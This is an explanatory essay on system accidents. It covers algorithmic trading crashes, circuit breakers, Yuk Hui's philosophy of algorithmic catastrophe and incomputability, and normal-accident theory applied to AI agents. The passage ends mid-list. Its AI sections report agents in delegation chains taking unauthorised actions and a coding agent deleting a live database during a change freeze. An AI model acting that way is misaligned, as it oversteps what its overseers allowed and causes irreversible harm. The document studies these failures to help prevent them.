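If people cannot react in time, each firm has to build its precautions into its software. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) examines what happens when firms do this well. Between 2017 and 2020, Min and Borch and their colleagues did 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly trading firms, banks and hedge funds. Min and Borch also studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that used machine learning to devise its trading strategies. They visited three times, interviewed 18 people and read 324 pages of internal documents.

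They argue that automated markets have both properties that make normal accidents likely. The United States had thirteen national stock exchanges and more than 40 other trading venues, with thousands of firms pursuing different strategies across them, so nobody can predict how the programs will affect one another. The programs also monitor the same order books and react within millionths of a second, which leaves no slack. In the Flash Crash, some of the safeguards made the disruption worse, as Perrow would have expected.

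Tyler Capital, by contrast, behaved much like the high-reliability organisations that Roberts and others studied. Its staff monitored their trading system from London through two transatlantic cables, which the network provider had laid far apart in case one failed. In February 2017 a ship dragged its anchor through both. The trading program ran on a computer beside the exchange's own in Illinois, so it could have kept trading as normal. But the firm could now monitor it only by a slower route, and the head of trading judged this inadequate and switched it off. In 2018 the firm hired lawyers to put it through a simulated disaster and a mock investigation, and staff had to disable some of their own controls to make the disaster possible.

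Min and Borch admit that Tyler Capital had gone further than most firms and had an interest in looking good, so they checked what people told them against documents and observation. But they studied only one careful firm, so they cannot tell how much its habits reduced accidents. Leveson and colleagues found the same weakness in the research on aircraft carriers. The decision to switch off also took nearly 30 minutes, which is a long time given that Knight lost its money in 45.

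Precautions that protect each trading firm can make the market as a whole less stable. Firms often compare the fast price feed they buy from an exchange with a slower public feed, and stop trading if the two differ. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public data for several stocks was delayed by more than 20 seconds on average. Many programs detected a mismatch and withdrew, as their owners intended, which also removed their offers to buy from the market.

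In a simple example, ten firms each offer to buy 100 contracts at every whole-number price from 100 downwards, and somebody has to sell 3,000 contracts at once. In the first case, the firms stay in the market whatever happens. In the second, each firm automatically stops buying once the price has fallen by a set amount. Two firms stop after a fall of 1, two more after a fall of 2, and so on.

| Price | Sold if all firms stay | Firms left, with switches | Sold, with switches |
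|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 8 | 800 |
| 98 | 1,000 | 6 | 600 |
| 97 | – | 4 | 400 |
| 96 | – | 2 | 200 |

The switches double the fall, from 2 points to 4. They also leave the market with no buyers, because the last two firms switch off at 95. If the seller had one more contract to sell, it would have to accept whatever absurdly low bid was left in the book, which is how Accenture shares traded at one cent.

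Each firm still has a good reason to keep its switch. Suppose a contract gains or loses $1 per point. One of the two most cautious firms buys 100 contracts at 100, stops, and is down $400 when the price reaches 96. Had it stayed in while the others used their switches, the price would have ended at 97, but the firm would have bought more contracts on the way down and lost $600. Had all ten firms stayed, each would have lost only $300. In the real Flash Crash, prices recovered within minutes, so firms that kept buying could have profited, but they could not have known this at the time.

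The evidence for the paradox is less clear than the example suggests. The joint report concluded that pauses over faulty data did not play a dominant part in the crash, while later work by Aldrich and colleagues gives them more weight. No one can test how the afternoon would have gone without them. Firms also stopped trading because prices had fallen so far. Automatic orders to sell at a set loss had a similar effect, since each sale could push the price low enough to trigger the next.

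Min and Borch suggest requiring market makers, the firms that receive benefits for continuously offering to buy and sell, to stay in the market when prices fall. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and a similar rule in Amsterdam excused them in extreme volatility, when they were most needed. But a firm whose program has gone wrong must be able to leave, as Knight's case shows, so the rule would have to distinguish such a firm from one that merely fears a loss.

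### Circuit breakers since the crash

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. Unlike a private switch, it stops and restarts trading for everyone at once, so no firm has to trade in a falling market alone. For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. In May 2010 the United States had a market-wide breaker, but it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell slightly less than that. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rules for slowing trading, but they did not bind its competitors.

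In June 2010 regulators began to require a five-minute pause on every exchange when a large company's share price moved 10% in five minutes. The first trades at absurd prices could still go through. From April 2013 this rule was replaced by a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each share's average price over the past five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere. Regulators also tightened the market-wide breaker, which now halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

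These rules have made a repeat of Accenture's one-cent trades much less likely, but their other results have been mixed. During heavy selling on the morning of 24 August 2015, they triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. With some of those shares paused, arbitrageurs could not tell what the basket was worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices fell further after some of the halts, but investors were reacting to real news, and the index did not reach the 13% limit on any of those days.

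A badly chosen trading limit can cause the rush to sell that it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, when trading resumed after the first halt, investors hurried to sell before a second halt locked them in, and the market reached the 7% limit within about two minutes. The authorities suspended the rule the next day, less than a week after it took effect.

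Pauses also work less well when they cover only part of a market. When the pound suddenly fell about 9% against the dollar on 7 October 2016, the CME's safeguards paused trading in sterling futures, but most currency trading happens elsewhere. The Bank for International Settlements reported in 2017 that some firms relied on those futures to set their prices and seem to have withdrawn when futures trading stopped.

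American stock exchanges avoid that problem because they must all use the same bands, but they therefore all depend on whoever calculates the bands. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the software that published the bands led to trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, briefly traded at $185.10 before the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

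## Yuk Hui on algorithmic catastrophe, from 2015

The price bands that failed in June 2024 were meant to prevent accidents in the stock market. Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who first studied computer engineering, thinks that in automated societies, rules meant to control chance often produce a new kind of accident, as these did. In *Algorithmic Catastrophe* (2015), subtitled "the Revenge of Contingency", he argues that automated algorithms can now cause catastrophes without any physical material failing. He counts the Flash Crash among them, and treats Wiener's 1960 article and Stephen Hawking's remarks about AI as warnings of further catastrophes.

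### Reason against chance

Hui begins with Virilio's original accident, the failure that comes with each invention, but he also asks what people were trying to achieve by inventing things, and finds an answer in Plato's *Protagoras*. Socrates observes that people choose badly because nearby pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects look larger to the eye. He proposes an art of measurement to correct the illusion. Someone who could weigh pleasures and pains exactly would no longer be misled by appearances, and their life would depend less on luck, or *tuche*. Hui calls this Plato's "anti-tragic theater", a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Greek tragedies show good people ruined by events outside their control, whereas Socrates wants people to use reason to assess events before they happen.

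People also build their reasoning into tools, tables, procedures and eventually programs. Hui calls this the exteriorization of reason. It removes some uncertainty but makes people depend on what they build. A river wall, for example, stops ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it, and the rare flood that comes over the top does far more damage than the old ones did.

Aristotle separated luck (*tuche*), which belongs to beings that can choose, from the automatic (*automaton*), which also covers animals and lifeless things. Hui argues that the automaton, in the modern sense of a machine that runs by itself, is now creating a new form of *tuche*. Strictly speaking, Aristotle would not have allowed this, because a program does not deliberate and so cannot have luck, but the play on words points to a real risk. A modern automatic process works the same way nearly every time, so people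 stop checking it and connect other things to it, which makes the damage worse when it goes wrong.

### Second nature

Hui then separates two kinds of contingency that he thinks Virilio did not distinguish. One belongs to the laws of nature. The French philosopher Émile Boutroux argued in 1874 that these laws did not have to be what they are. He arranged the world in levels, from matter through living things to human beings, and held that nobody could deduce the laws of a higher level from those of a lower one. For instance, living things obey the laws of chemistry, but in Boutroux's view those laws do not require living things to exist.

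The other kind belongs to what Hui calls second nature, the combined natural and technical world that people create by exteriorizing their reason. His example is Japan's Fukushima nuclear accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down as designed, and emergency generators began powering the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site, which was prepared for waves less than half that height. It flooded most of the generators, and three reactor cores melted. Explaining the disaster requires both the earthquake and the plant's design. Hui calls this combined structure organic because its natural and technical parts behave as one whole.

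The distinction is useful because it shows what people could have done differently. Nobody could have stopped used nuclear fuel from giving off heat, but the plant's owner could have put the generators higher up. In 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site might exceed 15 metres, but by 2011 the company still had not built a higher wall. The term "second nature" can obscure the fact that particular people chose where the generators went, because it suggests a landscape in which people happen to live.

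### Failures that designers expect

Engineers often deal with this second nature by assuming that parts of it will fail. Hui's example is "everything fails", a design principle of Amazon's cloud computing business.

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 disks, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. It will lose about 200 disks a year, or nearly four a week, and the chance of a week without a failure is only about 2%. Nobody knows which disk will fail next, but the company can expect failures almost every week, so it keeps several copies of its customers' data and routinely replaces disks.

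Hui concludes that designers who plan for a failure make it only relatively contingent. A particular disk might not have failed on a particular day, but the system as a whole has already allowed for the failure. Aristotle's definition supports a similar conclusion, since it excludes regular events. A broken disk is an accident in a single home computer, but a regular event in a data centre large enough for disks to break every week.

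This approach works for failures that engineers can count, but not for a flaw in the program that manages all the copies, because nobody can know the failure rate of an unnoticed mistake.

### A failure of reason

Hui is mainly concerned with failures of this uncounted kind. Unlike a steel beam, which breaks when it can no longer carry its load, a program has no material to wear out, and its instructions do not change with use. Hui therefore argues that when an algorithm causes a catastrophe, reason has failed. Someone wrote a rule, and a machine followed it and produced a result nobody wanted. The danger is immanent, meaning that it comes from the system's own operation rather than from an outside cause such as a storm or an enemy.

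Acceleration makes such failures harder to correct because human judgement lags behind. Hui credits this argument to Wiener.

Hui is right that software can cause a disaster without any part breaking, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander, but older technology can fail this way too. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State broke apart in a moderate wind in November 1940, four months after it opened. The steel was not defective. The error was in the designers' reasoning, because they had not understood how wind could make such a slender deck twist. Many computer failures, on the other hand, have material causes, such as a worn disk or a cable cut by an anchor.

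Ease of copying is a better way to distinguish algorithms from bridges. A company can install the same faulty program on a million computers in an afternoon, whereas engineers have to build each bridge separately and may notice a problem as they work.

### Can investigators find the cause?

Hui also argues that investigators can trace an industrial accident to its causes, while algorithmic catastrophes escape control.

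Knight Capital's loss fits this claim poorly. SEC investigators traced it to one omitted update and explained how the omission led to millions of unwanted trades. Software failures are often easier to investigate than physical ones, because programs keep logs and engineers can rerun the same code with the same input. Investigators at Three Mile Island could not rerun the meltdown, and they could give only a probable reason for the pump failure that started the accident.

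But Knight's staff could do little of this that morning. The unwanted shares were piling up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares had come from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures. Another part of the system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the program that was still sending orders. The SEC published its explanation more than 14 months later.

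So Hui is wrong that people can't trace algorithmic accidents, though his claim is more plausible if it means they can't trace them in time. That problem isn't peculiar to algorithms, since the operators at Three Mile Island took over two hours to discover an open valve.

*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, argues that the SEC's order cannot serve as a post-mortem. Much of the order lists safeguards Knight lacked, such as a second technician to check the work. Any of these might have prevented the loss, but their absence does not explain why competent people thought the installation was complete. The order was also a legal settlement, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings. These are good reasons not to treat the order as a full explanation of how the firm worked, but they cast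 little doubt on its account of the sequence of technical events.

The Flash Crash gives Hui better support, since researchers still disagree about its cause despite years of work with detailed records. The cause is hard to establish because thousands of firms were reacting to each other, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to see what difference it made. The same difficulty would arise in a panic among human traders, who leave worse records.

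### Laws that could change

Hui ends the article with Quentin Meillassoux, a French philosopher who takes contingency further than Boutroux did. In *After Finitude* (2006), Meillassoux argues that only contingency itself is necessary and that everything else could be otherwise. Even the laws of nature could change at any moment for no reason, a condition he calls hyper-chaos. Habdankaitė (2021), in *Ontologies of the Future in Contemporary Philosophy*, explains that this uncertainty is a feature of reality, not a gap in our knowledge. Better instruments would therefore not reduce it.

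Meillassoux rejects the objection that if the laws could change at any moment, they would surely have done so by now. He replies that this treats the laws like a die. If a die lands on six a thousand times in a row, we conclude that something is making it do so, because we know there are six possible results and can work out how unlikely the run is. For the laws of nature, he argues, there is no total number of possibilities. He relies on the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that any set has more subsets than members. Three objects, for example, have eight subsets, counting the empty one. The same holds for infinite sets, so there is always a larger infinity and no set of everything. Without a total, nobody can calculate how likely the laws were to change.

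This may well block the calculation, but it gives us no reason to expect stable laws either.

Hui uses Meillassoux to suggest what he calls a speculative aesthetics of algorithmic catastrophes. This may have some value as a way of imagining events that reason cannot foresee, but it does not help explain any of the events, because hyper-chaos applies equally to a server that crashes and to one that keeps running. The laws of nature also stayed the same in all of Hui's examples. Knight's old code could lose the firm so much money only because its computers followed their instructions so reliably.

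### Systems that feed on contingency

In the 2015 article, Hui treats contingency mostly as a cause of failure. In his book *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), he is more interested in systems that make use of it.

In programming, a recursive procedure calls itself. For example, a program can count the files on a disk by counting those in one folder and then applying the same procedure to every folder inside it. A few lines of code can handle any number of folders. Hui told Lovink, in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, that recursion fascinated him as a student because it was "the true spirit of automation". In the book he uses the word more broadly, for any process that keeps returning to itself, slightly changed each time, like a spiral. He traces the idea to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which describes a kind of judgement that starts from a particular case and must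 find the rule for it.

Hui's central contrast is between linear and recursive systems. In a machine built on linear cause and effect, a contingent event may bring down the whole system. A recursive system needs contingent events to develop. He says this is true of both living organisms and machine learning.

Suppose a baker uses a program to forecast how many loaves customers will want. After each day, the program moves its forecast one-fifth of the way towards that day's actual demand. If the forecast starts at 100 and customers want 150 loaves every day, the next forecasts are 110, 118 and 124.4, and they keep rising towards 150. The unexpected demand improves the forecast, whereas a baker who always made 100 loaves would be 50 loaves short every day.

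But the same rule also adjusts to false reports. If a faulty till reports a demand for 100,000 loaves, a forecast of 100 jumps to 20,080. Even if the real demand is 100 and every later report is correct, the forecast takes 21 days to fall below 300. The baker who always made 100 loaves would have been unaffected. A recursive system can therefore adapt to some accidents that would defeat a fixed rule, but it can also prolong the effects of an accident that a fixed rule would not have responded to. Its designers have to decide which unexpected reports it should adjust to, for instance by making it reject any report above 1,000.

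The historical contrast is less sharp than Hui suggests. He gives the steam engine as an example of a linear machine, but in 1788 James Watt began fitting his engines with a governor, which let in less steam when the engine ran too fast and more when it ran too slowly. Wiener's cybernetics, which Hui treats as part of the break with the older kind of machine, was a general theory of such feedback.

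Hui's worries also change in the book. Díaz Alva (2023), in *Technics and Contingency*, quotes him as saying that recursive algorithms "domesticate" contingency to make it useful, which involves "a reduction of the contingent to the most probable". A music service, for instance, may learn from a listener's odd choices and then recommend whatever similar listeners usually play next. The danger is that the system works too well and leaves people fewer ways to depart from its predictions. Hui told Lovink that philosophy has to resist this totalizing tendency, and gave social credit systems as an example.

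Breakdowns still happen, however. The publisher's summary in V-A-C's edition of *Recursivity and Contingency* places the book in an era when environmental disasters and algorithmic failures are part of everyday life. A system that handles thousands of small surprises may still fail on one unlike anything it has learned from.

### The halting problem

Hui's examples so far leave open whether anything in algorithms themselves makes them contingent. In the abstract for his talk *On Algorithmic Catastrophe*, he asks what an algorithm is and "how can we conceptualize the algorithmic contingency?" One possible answer comes from a well-known limit on what programs can do.

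Some programs never stop. Suppose a program starts with a whole number, keeps subtracting 2, and stops only if it reaches exactly 0. Given 6, it stops after three subtractions. Given 7, it goes from 1 to −1 and never stops. Other cases are much harder to judge. A program that searches through whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and stops only if it finds one, will never stop, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that.

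The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. A modern version of the proof begins by assuming that there is a checker that always gives the right answer. We could then use it to write another program, called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

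Now suppose we give Contrary its own text. Contrary runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Mathematicians call a problem like this incomputable.

Incomputability does not explain any of the algorithmic catastrophes Hui names, even though it is a limit on algorithms as such. Fukushima flooded, and Amazon's disks wear out. The trading programs in the Flash Crash performed fairly simple steps, but it was hard to predict what thousands of firms would do together.

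Knight Capital looks more promising, because its old function kept going when it should have stopped. But Turing proved only that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop, and Knight needed to test just one. If an engineer had sent a test order through the function in 2005, after Knight moved the counter, the fault would probably have been obvious.

Incomputability does matter to safety, but less dramatically. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published an extension of Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. As a result, no tool can decide correctly, for every program, whether it meets a given specification. Verification tools either give no answer for some programs or rely on people or AI models to supply the difficult parts of a proof. These are real limitations, but they do not prevent engineers from proving that a particular program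 is correct.

### Is contingency inside computation?

Several philosophers think incomputability is important for reasons that have little to do with accidents. Díaz Alva divides the debate between the externality thesis, that contingency comes to computing from elsewhere, such as its users and surroundings, and the internality thesis, that it belongs to computing itself. He places Hui on the external side because Hui equates the contingent with the improbable, which depends on what people can foresee. Hui calls algorithmic catastrophe immanent, but the systems he has in mind include people, markets and the sea.

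Parisi (2015), in *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable*, argues for the internal position. She begins with Neil Johnson and his colleagues' study of very fast price spikes. She suggests that automated trading has become a second nature of its own, a kind of thought that follows rules but has no human purpose, and insists that its contingency is not a glitch.

Parisi's argument depends on Omega, a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined. Omega is the probability that a program will eventually stop if a coin toss chooses each of its binary digits. If a toy language has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, the chances of tossing them are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If only 0 and 110 stop, Omega is 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8. A real programming language has infinitely many programs. Its Omega still has an exact value, but no program can compute all the digits,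 because that would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Parisi concludes from this that randomness infects all rule-based processing. She attributes to Chaitin the view that the output of a computation is always greater than the input. That is not true of ordinary programs. A program that adds a thousand numbers produces one number. A program that prints a million zeros has a long output, but one line of code can describe it. Chaitin's theory implies that an output can contain no more information than the program and its input together, apart from a small fixed amount. Omega is an exactly defined number that no program can calculate, but a payroll system never has to calculate such numbers.

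Lotti, in *Fundamentals of Algorithmic Markets*, also applies theories of incomputability to finance, and argues that both trading and algorithms depend on contingency. Traders do depend on uncertainty about prices, but this uncertainty would exist even if every question about trading programs were computable, because people would still disagree about what shares are worth.

M. Beatrice Fazi defends a more careful version of the internal position in *Contingent Computation* (2018). On her view, a program that works correctly and follows its rules exactly can still be contingent. In a passage that Díaz Alva quotes, she says we should not understand the contingency of computing as "a capacity for accident".

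Fazi draws on Turing and on Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms of a suitable kind and rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Mathematicians can add more axioms, but there will always be more such statements. Likewise, a computer can always calculate another digit of an endless number. For Fazi, each computation makes something definite out of an infinity it can never use up. She takes this picture from Alfred North Whitehead, a British philosopher who thought the world consists of brief events, each settling something previously open. In *Machines That Create*, Fazi (2024) reconsiders the book's central argument, that computation can produce something genuinely new, in light of generative AI.

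This is a different sense of contingency from the one that matters when a bank's computers stop. Once an ordinary program, its input and the machine's state are fixed, the result could not have been otherwise. Fazi has a good argument against the view that calculation could capture all of reality, but it does not explain why a system failed, and is not meant to. Díaz Alva follows her in setting aside glitches, and he names Hui's algorithmic catastrophe as one of the topics he will not discuss.

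Hansen (2024), who shares Fazi's interest in Whitehead, also criticizes her argument in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself*. He points out that every event in Whitehead's system has both a physical and a conceptual side, so no event can be purely formal. If axioms alone made computation contingent, it would be contingent before any computer had run. Hansen argues that contingency arises only when a concrete process settles on one outcome. For him, computing is distinctive because it involves an "encounter of formal infinity and physical finitude".

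The Patriot missile battery that failed in 1991 shows how such an encounter can cause an accident, although Hansen does not discuss it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One-tenth never ends in binary, just as one-third never ends in decimals, and the computer cut it off to fit its memory. Each tenth of a second was therefore off by about 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error grew to about a third of a second, in which time an incoming missile travels more than half a kilometre.

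The accident required a fraction that is endless in binary, a computer with limited memory and soldiers who left it running for days. The case supports Hansen in that the fraction did no harm by itself. But the accident had nothing to do with incomputability. One-tenth is easy to compute to any accuracy, and an engineer could have calculated the error by hand.

Díaz Alva thinks Fazi and Hansen are compatible, because Fazi describes the formal operations of computing and Hansen describes the media that use them. Hansen agrees only in part. He accepts the formal operations as an abstraction from physical processes but denies that they are a separate source of contingency. His version is more useful for understanding accidents because it directs attention to actual machines and the conditions in which people use them.

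### Hui on ChatGPT

Hui's later work focuses less on breakdowns. In *Sketch of an Axiology of Contingency*, Hui asks what value contingency has, and adapts the opening of St John's Gospel by replacing "word" with "contingency".

*ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui's essay in e-flux, compares predictions about AI with eschatology, religious teaching about the end of the world. Hui draws on Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that modern philosophies of history were secular versions of such teaching. People who expect machines to save or destroy humanity may be repeating an old story. That could explain why the predictions are so popular, but it does not show that they are false. Wiener's argument that people may be too slow to correct a machine with the wrong purpose does not depend on any belief about the end of the world.

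Hui also reconsiders the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise give the right answers without understanding them. Hui objects that Searle had a linear machine with fixed rules in mind, while machine learning is recursive. Searle could reply that the rulebook might include instructions for revising the rulebook, and the person could follow those without understanding Chinese either. Recursion matters more for safety than for this argument, because past tests are weaker evidence of what a system will do if it keeps changing its own rules.

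Hui wants people to treat AI as a prosthesis that extends what they can do, not as a rival. Díaz Alva criticises this general view of technology, arguing that many programs now act too quickly for anyone to experience what they are doing, and too independently to count as extensions of a person. But speed alone does not make a program independent of the people it serves. High-speed trading seems to fit Díaz Alva's description, yet the owners of trading programs still choose what the programs are for, keep the profits and can switch them off.

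Reviews of *Recursivity and Contingency* were not hostile, and Erkan (2020), in *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, credits it with a rigorous analysis of algorithmic culture. The most pointed challenge came from Lovink, who asked why Hui spoke of the "evolution" and "emergence" of systems that engineers had deliberately made. Hui replied mainly that the old opposition between machines and organisms no longer holds. This does not really answer the question, which is partly about responsibility. According to the SEC, Knight chose in 2003 to leave the old code on its servers instead of deleting it, though to an outsider its trading system might have seemed to have evolved into something nobody understood.

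## Accident theory applied to AI, from 2018

Knight Capital's engineers could read the old code that caused the firm's losses, but nobody can read an AI model in the same way, because it learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. In 2018 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* that AI was therefore prone to the kind of accident Perrow had described. Even AI built for one narrow task is often opaque, and its owners connect it tightly to other automated systems. They also tend to use it in competition with rivals, where stopping to check puts them at a disadvantage. Maas expected errors to spread quickly through such systems, and people to struggle to contain them or even notice them in time.

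Maas thought large cascading errors were inevitable, but that regulation could still be useful. If the danger comes partly from how systems are connected, regulators can regulate those connections. They learn little about them by testing one program in isolation. They also need to know what receives the program's output, how soon that system acts on it, and whether anyone could intervene before it does.

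Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, applied the same theory and examined a public database that then held 92 AI incidents. They found some malicious intent in only eight. The other 84 were not necessarily normal accidents, since failures of a single component are more common. They also warn that an AI system that explains its own faults has one more part that can fail. A wrong explanation may delay a diagnosis more than no explanation would, much as misleading instruments did at Three Mile Island.

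Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, considered AI already highly complex, but mostly described tight coupling as something that would arrive once different algorithms interacted directly. They thought a normal accident was only a matter of time. Their account places AI among the complex systems on Perrow's chart, moving from the loosely coupled university towards the tightly coupled nuclear plant.

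AI also differs from a nuclear plant in two ways that the chart leaves out. It is easy to obtain, so no regulator has a list of where it is used. Its makers also release it unfinished and keep changing it while other people depend on it.

### What agents changed

The direct interaction that Bianchi and colleagues expected has since arrived, mainly through AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model plus software that lets it plan a step, carry it out, observe the result and repeat. An agent can therefore send a payment or change a file before a person reads its answer.

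They distinguish three settings by who is in charge. An insurer may run every agent that processes its claims. It may send an agent into a marketplace where other firms' agents follow agreed rules. Or it may deploy an agent on the open internet, where no one governs the whole. With each step, the insurer's own controls cover fewer of the possible failures. Perrow's advice to redesign or abandon a dangerous system assumes that the system has an owner, but nobody owns the whole system of agents on the open internet.

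### How errors pass between agents

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. No part appears to have failed on its own. If another agent takes the technician's place, it may treat the procedure as established fact and pass it on, and the third or fourth agent in the chain has even less evidence that it might be wrong.

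Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how quickly such errors build up. If each step is correct with probability *p*, provided all the earlier steps were correct, then *L* steps are all correct with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. When *p* is 95%, a run of 13 steps has a 51% chance of being free of errors, and a run of 100 steps has a 0.6% chance.

The same formula gives the maximum spacing between checks. For the chance of an error-free stretch to be at least a target *τ*, the stretch can be at most ln *τ* / ln *p* steps long, rounded down. A target of 50% allows 13 steps, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. If each check repairs 99% of faulty stretches, the chance that at least one fault gets through is about 3.8%.

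A single check at the end would have a lower failure rate, about 1%, but only if it could repair a hundred steps' worth of errors as reliably as thirteen. It would also come too late for anything irreversible. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes.

These figures are only illustrative, because agents also correct some of their own mistakes. In experiments that Li and colleagues describe, earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without first reasoning in writing. One model that did reason first stayed fairly stable over a hundred turns.

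A check also needs information from outside the chain. Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a scientific paper. An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, so people who read only the paper cannot tell them apart, however many of them there are. Someone has to look for the cited work. Among biomedical papers from early 2026, roughly one in every 277 contained an invented reference. An agent that reads another agent's message saying a task is complete is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island who trusted the valve's light.

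### Evidence from recorded runs

The best-known collection of failures predates the most capable agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks in which several language models work together. They studied 150 runs closely to develop a list of failure types, then measured how common each type was in the whole collection. The final list has 14 types in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

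*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the shares from an earlier version of the study, which had just over 200 runs. Specification accounted for 42% of failures, breakdowns between agents for 37% and poor checking for 21%. These are shares of failures and do not show how often runs fail. They only partly support Perrow's theory. More than a third of the failures arose between agents, but the largest group came from instructions and roles that designers could have improved beforehand.

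*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) details cases in which groups of agents failed while estimating the probabilities of events. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. Adding reviewers can therefore remove a right answer as well as a wrong one, though single cases cannot show how often this happens.

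*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure, because the causes often interact. But it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, whereas research on high-reliability organisations examined only organisations with good records. Without comparing failures and successes, nobody can tell whether a habit causes failures or is simply common.

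Pan and colleagues report two further experimental findings from 2026. The first is about delegation, in which one agent hands part of a task to another, which may hand part of that to a third. In some hierarchies with a central coordinator, agents in longer chains completed more of their tasks but also took more unauthorised actions. A company that measured only completed tasks would see only the improvement. One plausible reason for the unauthorised actions is that agents don't always pass restrictions on. A coordinator may have been told that a customer database is off limits, while the agent three levels down receives only a request for customers' addresses.

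The second finding is that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so one that checks another's work may miss its errors.

### Lessons from older disasters

Experiments on agents leave out the companies that build and deploy them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good scores for a component provide little information about the safety of the system around it. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model separates one group from another, such as sick patients from healthy ones.

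In one of their examples, an American healthcare program used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spent far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, and more accurate predictions of cost would not have helped. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

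Kroll and colleagues identify six failings behind earlier disasters. Organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and leave hard decisions to whoever operates the system. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, ran an internal test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. Its risk staff responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by depositors destroyed it.

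The last failing matters especially for agents, because companies often promise that a person will supervise them. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed a cyclist it had failed to recognise, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because they gradually lose track of what is happening when they are not in control. The supervisor may then do little to improve safety but take most of the blame.

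Kroll and colleagues doubt that a company can install a safety culture like a piece of software, or that appointing an official critic achieves much if managers can ignore the criticism. Their most practical model comes from large internet companies, where managers agree in advance how much a service may fail. A service that is meant to work 99.9% of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up that allowance, its engineers can delay new features, and overruling them is deliberately made hard. The method works because everyone can measure whether a website is down. It would be harder to apply to agents until companies agree on what to count as a failure.

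*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how standards slip. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, a shift that didn't require anyone to be reckless or dishonest.

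Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this drift in past disasters and argue that all four now affect AI companies:

- Competition turns safety work into an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous.
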